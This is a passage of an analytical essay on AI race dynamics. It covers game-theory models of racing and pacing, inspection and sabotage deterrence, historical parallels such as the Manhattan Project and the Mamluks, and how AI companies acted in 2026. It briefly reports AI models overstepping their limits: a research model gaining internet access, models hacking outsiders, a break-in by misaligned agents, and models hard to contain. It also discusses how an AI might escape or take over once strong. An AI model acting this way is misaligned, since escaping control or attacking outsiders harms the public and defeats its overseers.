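Some made-up numbers show when each strategy is an equilibrium. Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Safety moves at half of full speed, and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up half of its net growth of 10%, or 5% a year. If only one slows, it gives up half of its own 20%, or 10% a year. A yearly risk of disaster reduces expected profits in much the same way as slower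 growth does, so the outcome depends on how the risk compares with those two figures:

- below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not;
- between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1% and 2%, because the firms would have to slow down much less to match its pace. So faster safety research makes the AI safer and also makes restraint more attractive.

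In the middle range, the firms again need trust. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and only slightly ahead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races. If the rival will slow down once it has caught up, slowing down leads to permanent safety. The firms can sustain this outcome by keeping to the safe pace and threatening to race for ever if any firm exceeds it.

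Restraint also has to start early enough. Suppose, in the made-up example, that the risk is 8% a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Two firms that are level with each other will then wait up to about 2.3 years for safety to catch up. If safety is further behind than that, waiting costs them too much and they keep racing despite the danger, even under the pacing strategy.

The model's largest simplification is that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about whether their current AI systems are above it. On the other hand, a disaster in the model costs the firms only their profits. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would find restraint easier.

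### Why Tan's racers do not stop

Greater danger favours restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it enlarges the range in which developers race at a loss. The disaster hits both players equally in both models, so the disagreement must come from other assumptions:

| Assumption | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What a player chooses | when to make one irreversible deployment | a speed, which it can change at any time |
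| What the rival does | accelerates whatever we do | sees what we do and can respond |
| Who gets the prize | almost all of it goes to whoever is first | both firms earn profits until a disaster |
| What our waiting does to the risk | nothing, because the rival deploys anyway | it lowers the risk if we are the leader |

The last assumption makes the shared loss cancel out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader will slow down for a while if the risk is above the higher boundary, even against a rival that always races, because the leader is safe until the rival catches up. Only the leader can change the risk by slowing down. A firm that is behind races even under the pacing strategy, much as Tan's developers do.

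Which model fits may depend on the stage of the race. While AI improves step by step and rivals can see the results, developers have many chances to slow down and respond to each other. Tan's assumptions fit better if one last step would give somebody a decisive advantage, since a rival could not respond afterwards. Restraint should therefore be easier to establish well before that step than just before it.

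### Models that outsiders cannot see

Firms can respond to each other only if they know what the others have built, and the most advanced models are often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that abandons the safe pace can then race unseen for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lasting lead.

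In the made-up example, restraint survives a delay of up to about one year if the risk is 5.5% a year, two years if it is 6%, and eight years if it is 8%. In an industry where growth, risk and discounting were all ten times as fast, the two-year limit would shrink to about 11 weeks. If the risk is above the higher boundary, restraint survives any delay, because neither firm would want to race even if its rival couldn't see it.

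The paper's remedy is to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the companies and report on models before release. The evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable the models were. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models work against their developers, which is useful to know but would not reveal a secret sprint.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that safety audits are no substitute for limits on speed. In Gan's model, three companies each make a single, permanent choice about how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only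 one company adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but not by as much.

Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the risk only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to have little effect on the race. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it sets no limit on speed.

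If the companies each published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice they would publish late and withhold some research, and what they did publish would also inform foreign rivals. Gan's results are more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's partly because the companies in Gan's model choose only once, so they cannot reward each other for slowing down. The scenario's percentages are judgements that Gan borrows to illustrate the model, not forecasts.

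### Checking how a rival uses its computers

Countries would need something like those evaluators, and most proposals start with computing power. Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the buildings and power supplies they need are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could look for secret data centres by studying satellite and infrared images, visiting suspicious sites and asking suppliers which customers had bought specialised parts. At declared sites, cameras could show whether anybody had moved or tampered with the chips. Inspectors could also check the buildings' design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

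Such checks do not have to catch every cheat. Suppose we think our rival is as likely to be cheating as complying, and that inspectors would catch four cheats out of five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, we can be 83% sure that the rival is complying. In the earlier example with p at 20%, we had to be 44% sure before holding back, or 80% if we thought a rival's victory as bad as losing control. These inspections would be enough in both cases, but not in Katzke and Futerman's example, where the United States had to be 90% sure.

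The main weakness is that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which are much harder to find from the air. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips from owner to owner could still work. If researchers learned to train a superintelligence with far fewer chips, counting chips would be a less reliable way to tell what a rival was doing.

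Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side often expose the other side's secrets. Treaties work best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that a country has not built into its army and economy. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on Coe and Vaynman's research, think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

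They are probably too optimistic about the first condition. Companies improve their commercial models with the same chips, staff and methods that they would use to build a superintelligence, so there is no obvious line between developing a better product and working on a banned superintelligence. Inspectors could measure how much computing a training run used, but governments would still have to agree on a limit.

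Governments can make inspections less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing. Inspectors could then visit without seeing military secrets and judge a site's activity from its electricity use, because nothing else there would draw much power. The report rates both rules as highly feasible within one or two years.

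Tan expects even good inspections to slow the race during development but leave a dangerous final stage, in which one side could abandon restraint and finish building the AI. He suggests that the rivals share the benefits of winning to make that less tempting.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a treaty ineffective if nobody can verify compliance, and they propose relying on fear of sabotage as well. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a country that makes a bid for superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

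*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, says that countries might end up in such a stand-off by default. As precedents, it cites the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's.

A threat of sabotage can restrain even a government that thinks AI is easy to control, unlike the other reasons for restraint. In Papenhausen's game with p at 5%, racing against a rival that holds back was worth 0.5, so each side was tempted to cheat. Suppose that a cheat whose project is wrecked gets −1. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

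Critics mainly doubt that rivals would know when to act, which is the central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a project can come close to superintelligence without looking any different from outside. A country might therefore wait too long for clear evidence, or bomb a harmless data centre on a suspicion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that rivals must be able to interrupt the project early enough to prevent superintelligence.

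Sabotage could also become more violent as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, the arrangement would depend on threats to use missiles. In Root's first model of the United States and China, each side moves only once and both sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse.

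Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent supremacy. In their view, countries will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and the useful question is how to make the situation stable. That is a reasonable answer to people who find the idea reckless, but it leaves open when a government should act.

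Inspections would help with that, since a country that can see inside its rival's data centres is less likely to attack one by mistake. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues also favour inspections and transparency. But a threat of sabotage works only while each country's projects remain open to attack, and a leader has good reason to protect its models from theft before it pauses, as discussed in the previous section. Security that keeps thieves out of a data centre may also keep saboteurs out, so a leader that secures its AI to pause safely could look to its rivals as if it were preparing to win.

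## Earlier weapons and armies that endangered their owners

People before the developers of superintelligence have made, or considered making, things that could destroy their owners as well as their enemies. In 1942 physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air, and in 1983 scientists warned the nuclear powers that a successful attack could starve the attacker. Biologists recently backed away from making an organism that might have killed them. A medieval Egyptian dynasty bought the army that overthrew it. These groups differed in how much they knew about the danger and how they responded to it.

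### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world.

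Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that this quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he got back. Compton stayed worried for longer. Teller told Web of Stories that Compton considered the danger one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

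Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, gave the fullest version of the argument in a secret 1946 report. Fusion can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed something close to the worst case, in which nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thinner at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce those, and in such bombs electrons would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering.

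The report nevertheless ends with a call for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Wiescher and Langanke write that when the physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, they lacked the data to rule out ignition. Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the early 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Bethe always maintained that ignition was impossible. But Teller wrote to a colleague in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from what they knew.

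### Nazi rule or the end of the world

Compton reportedly said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a view that bears directly on the replacement argument. The usual source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Philip Ball's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. But the remark is more reliable for appearing in the memoir, which shows that Compton held this view in 1956. The evidence that he put it that way in 1942 depends on his memory.

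The numerical threshold has much weaker support. Buck wrote, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She paraphrases Compton here rather than quoting him. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. He also said that Compton never saw the calculations. In his memoir, Compton sets a stricter condition without a number, that nobody should make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Later writers have also misreported the figure. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million.

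If the threshold were genuine, it would imply a D far larger than the 9 mostly used in the examples so far. Suppose W is 1, L is −1, and the alternative to building the bomb was certain Nazi rule. Someone who would accept that rule to avoid a three-in-a-million risk must put D at about 670,000. The median answers in the expert survey on AI, 5% and 10%, are more than 16,000 times Buck's figure.

The physicists did not have to make that choice, because calculations suggested the danger was negligible. Papenhausen notes that if the probability had been high, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt. Very few people were involved in the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, reports in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with civilian leaders.

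### A race with a rival who had not started

Compton brought up the Nazis because he thought they might be ahead. In June 1942 he warned Washington that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew.

That same month Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, became convinced that trying to build an atomic bomb was futile, and he put the money into the V-2 rocket. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. They put its wartime spending on nuclear research at about 10 million marks. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, which they estimate burdened the American economy about as much as 2 billion marks would have burdened Germany's, making the American effort about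 200 times as large.

Speer had also asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule. But Germany had no bomb because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

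By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's work on a bomb was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944, the scientist leading the search for German nuclear sites reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat, whose change of mind is described earlier, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first test, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative when the physicists took whatever risk remained.

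The essay *Are you really in a race?* calls both the Manhattan Project and the American missile programme of the late 1950s sprints based on a mistake. But nobody in Washington could have known this about the Manhattan Project in 1942, and underestimating Germany might have given Hitler the only atomic bombs in the world. Popp and colleagues lend this some support, since they think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs with an all-out effort from about mid-1940. Starting the project was therefore reasonable. Later evidence made little difference, which is harder to defend. Groves wanted proof that there was no German bomb, and spies can hardly ever prove that something does not exist.

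Anyone relying on premise 2, that a rival will build the AI anyway, can make the same mistake. Some rivals are racing, as the Soviet Union was when it built a hydrogen bomb soon after the United States. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake, and recommends spying vigorously on the rival's abilities and intentions, then assessing the results soberly.

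### An attack that starves the attacker

For nearly 40 years after Hiroshima, governments planned for nuclear war without knowing one of its main effects. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) recount how Paul Crutzen and John Birks first drew attention to the smoke from burning cities and forests. Toon, Turco and others then calculated that the smoke would cool the whole planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. Rain cannot wash out smoke that rises into the stratosphere, so the smoke can block sunlight for years and ruin harvests everywhere.

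In a book excerpt published by WTTW, Ellsberg writes that the American military expected its war plans of the early 1960s to kill about 600 million people. He argues that smoke from the attack would have starved nearly all of the three billion people then alive. By his account, the planned attack would have killed most Americans even if no enemy missile had reached the United States.

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, argued that a large first strike could be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, and proposed cutting arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. Robock and Toon (2012), in *Self-assured destruction*, make the same argument about much smaller modern arsenals. They calculate that a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs could make the world colder than it was in the Little Ice Age. Those 100 bombs have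 about 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons.

Deterrence normally depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. If Robock and Toon are right, smoke from a nuclear attack would cause famine in the attacker's own country, so even a strike that destroyed all the victim's nuclear weapons would not protect the attacker. But retaliation would also make less sense, because the smoke it produced would worsen the famine in the country that fired back.

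Scientists still dispute how severe the cooling would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that it would be much milder than the first models had predicted. The answer depends heavily on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

People also disagree about whether the theory of nuclear winter changed policy. Robock and others have argued that fear of nuclear winter helped to end the Cold War arms race, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that the models had influenced him. But the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. The number of warheads worldwide began to fall soon afterwards, but relations between the superpowers were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much the climate models contributed. Robock and Toon complained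 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that military planners still treated the climate effects as collateral damage and that treaties ignored them. The theory may have persuaded some leaders to want fewer weapons without changing military plans for using them.

Nuclear powers could also accept the theory and keep their arsenals. Accepting a comparable warning about superintelligence would require them not to build one if, as Ash argued, building one is the same as firing it.

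### Mirror bacteria

The clearest case of people stopping in time concerns a laboratory organism, the mirror bacterium, rather than a weapon. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules.

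Some biologists had hoped to make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They were partly curious and partly interested in using mirror-image molecules to make long-lasting drugs, which the body's enzymes would struggle to break down. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the same property could make a mirror bacterium extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

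The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

Researchers have met several times since to discuss where the research should stop, including in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. Few of the researchers defend making a whole mirror organism. They argue mainly about earlier steps, particularly making a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell make its own mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for making drugs, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

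Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous as the scientists fear. It might, for example, starve because it couldn't digest the food around it. The scientists called for restraint anyway, and most of their colleagues seem to have accepted it, which suggests that people don't always wait for proof of a danger before they act on it.

But scientists gave up little by holding back. Chemists can make most of the useful molecules without making an organism, and no country expects a mirror bacterium to give it world dominance. In the notation, W is small and L is close to zero. If W were 0.01 instead of 1 and D were still 9, the crossover p* would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. The biologists also spoke up while the goal was at least ten years away, before any company or army depended on reaching it. The episode shows that scientists can agree to leave something unbuilt, but it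 is weak evidence that they could do so with a technology as valuable as AI.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

The Mamluks were slave soldiers. Dealers bought boys, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and sold them to Muslim rulers. The rulers converted the boys to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them afterwards. Because the Mamluks had no family or land nearby, their masters expected them to be loyal to nobody else.

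As-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought large numbers of slave soldiers, known as Mamluks. He faced threats from crusaders and from rivals in his own family, and his Mamluks had stayed with him years earlier when most of his other troops deserted. The danger was already known, because Turkish slave soldiers had murdered a caliph in Iraq in 861. But his own Mamluks had served him very well, and rival princes were buying Mamluks too.

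In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and as-Salih died during the campaign. The Mamluks helped stop the French at Mansura in February 1250, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis. By then as-Salih's son, Turanshah, had arrived to take power and begun giving important posts to his own followers. On 2 May, less than a month after the victory over Louis, a group of Mamluks killed Turanshah. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years.

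The Mamluks, the most effective force available to the dynasty, had therefore won its war and then displaced it in Egypt. As-Salih might still have thought he had chosen well. Without them he could have lost Egypt to a relative or to the French, and he died in power, so the consequences fell on his son.

The Ottoman sultans relied for centuries on another slave army, the janissaries, who deposed and even killed sultans but never replaced the dynasty. Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826.

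### Hazards that do not choose

Nitrogen, smoke and bacteria cannot plan, so they do not change their behavior to pass a test. A physicist can measure how readily nitrogen fuses in a laboratory and expect the same of nitrogen in the sky. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could also assume the worst case for their reaction, because nuclei can at most react every time they touch. Biologists can test mirror-image proteins on immune cells without making anything that reproduces. Such tests still leave gaps, as the long argument over soot shows.

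The Mamluks were different because they had aims of their own, and their circumstances changed. While they depended on as-Salih, they benefited from being loyal. By 1250 they were the strongest force in Egypt and had a new master who threatened their position. Their years of good service had not shown what they would do then. AI developers have the same difficulty when they test a model that is still too weak to escape.

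Developers can inspect an AI's internal activity, retrain it and run thousands of copies through the same test, none of which a sultan could do with his Mamluk guards. But the Mamluks wanted familiar human things such as rank, money and safety, and they needed Egyptians to grow their food and pay their taxes. Most people in Egypt lived much as before under their new rulers, who defeated an invading Mongol army in 1260. An escaped superintelligence might not need anybody, so its builder could lose far more than the sultan's family did.

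### Conquistadors who obey

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overpower the others as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. The comparison conveys how large the gap in power might be. In it, the AI's owner is Spain, the AI is the conquistadors, and the rival is the Aztecs, so it supports racing only if the AI does what its owner wants. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate threat and say that one state's loss of control would endanger every state.

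Conquistadors often disobeyed the officials who sent them. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose Hernán Cortés to lead the expedition to Mexico, then tried to replace him, but Cortés sailed anyway in 1519. The next year Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and persuaded most of its men to join him, and Velázquez got nothing from the conquest.

The Spanish crown had more success controlling its conquistadors. It recognised Cortés as governor and later took away most of his power. When Gonzalo Pizarro led a revolt in Peru in the 1540s, the crown's representative won over many of his men with pardons and then executed Pizarro. The crown could do this because the conquistadors depended on Spain for ships, reinforcements, titles and the legal right to what they had seized. A superintelligence would depend on its builder for electricity and chips at first, but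 perhaps not for long.

A country that won the race with an AI it could not control might end up like Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés, then joined him and supplied thousands of the warriors who helped take the Aztec capital in 1521. They destroyed their old enemy and received some privileges for their help, but like the Aztecs, they became subjects of Spain.

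## What companies and governments have done while acknowledging the danger

Several people who run AI companies have publicly repeated warnings about the danger of AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus from September 2026 in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who believe such warnings have a selfish reason to hold back, at least if their rivals will too. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether they act on it.

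### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise suits a company that would be nearly as happy to see a careful rival win as to win itself, which makes L close to W. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as careful. By November 2026 Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, had the highest-scoring public model, and the two companies were still competing fiercely.

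Later safety policies mostly describe what a company will do if its rivals are careless. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that its own adoption of the rules "may depend on" whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

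Anthropic justifies its policy with the argument that the shared loss cancels out. If a careless rival has already created the danger, one more careless company adds little to it. As with Tan's version, the conclusion depends on how much danger the extra company adds, and the company making that estimate is the one with the most to gain from relaxing its rules. If every company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them.

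In February 2026, according to Time, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It promised instead to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition makes some sense, because in several of the race models only the leader can lower the risk by slowing down. Anthropic seemed to meet that condition by November, based on public rankings, and its leaders judge whether it meets the second.

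### The calls for pacing

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. At an earlier count of 1,095, signers made up about 4% of staff across the companies and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior employees were much more likely to sign than junior ones.

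The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, in case the world needs to buy time. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. They said every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so unilaterally.

Pachocki went further in early September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

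A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI and joined Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious. In posts quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

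Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, when it began helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

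His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but that step does not require it to slow down. The two steps that would require slowing down depend on what others do. The first step could still make the second more likely, because inspectors inside the companies could give each company the information it would need before matching another's restraint.

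Anthropic's rivals responded within hours to CEO Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. None of them offered in these replies to slow down first. The newspaper also noted that antitrust authorities might not let competitors agree to slow down, and that investors might not like a slower pace.

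Amodei once put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the same article. That figure covers more than loss of control, but if we use it as p and keep D at nine times W, a company should hold back once it sees about a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Two rivals publicly agreed with Amodei, so he arguably had reason to be that confident about them, though not about China.

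### What became of the plan

In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Congress turn his ideas into law. He listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. The last two matter most for the race, because Gan's model suggests that audits do little to slow the race without limits on speed.

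Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of those reasons depends on a rival. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he would, his objection to a pause is the replacement argument, but if not, he is relying on a high W and a low p, whatever China does. thezvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how it would find out that it couldn't. That is a fair objection to the promise to stop, because the evidence on reward-seeking models suggests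 that a dangerous model might look much like a safe one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept the promise to admit evaluators. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee could see, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control.

Amodei also defends waiting until 2026 to call for a slowdown. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He may be right about the research, but by the time the models were worth studying, two of the companies had or were seeking valuations of more than a trillion dollars each, and so had much more to lose by slowing down.

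### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In July, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios also reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning and said it would rewrite its safety rules.

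In another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described its new precautions in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

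The leading American company can change within weeks, so even an 11-day pause can hurt a company's competitive position. But 11 days is a small fraction of American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones, and an even smaller fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

On 29 September, during the last of these pauses, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. Basu adds that Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

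The July and September pauses each followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems. A company has its own reasons to stop and repair such a failure, because another break-in would hurt its customers, reputation and legal position far more than a competitor's. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop to avoid damage to itself, but weaker evidence that it would give up a lead to avoid a danger it shares with everyone.

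### Models that the staff do not want to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

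Anthropic is right about that, because a company that withholds its best model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so the race continues with fewer people watching. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint also becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide what they have built. Delaying release protects the public from hackers and other misusers, as when Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model earlier in the year, but it does much less to lower p.

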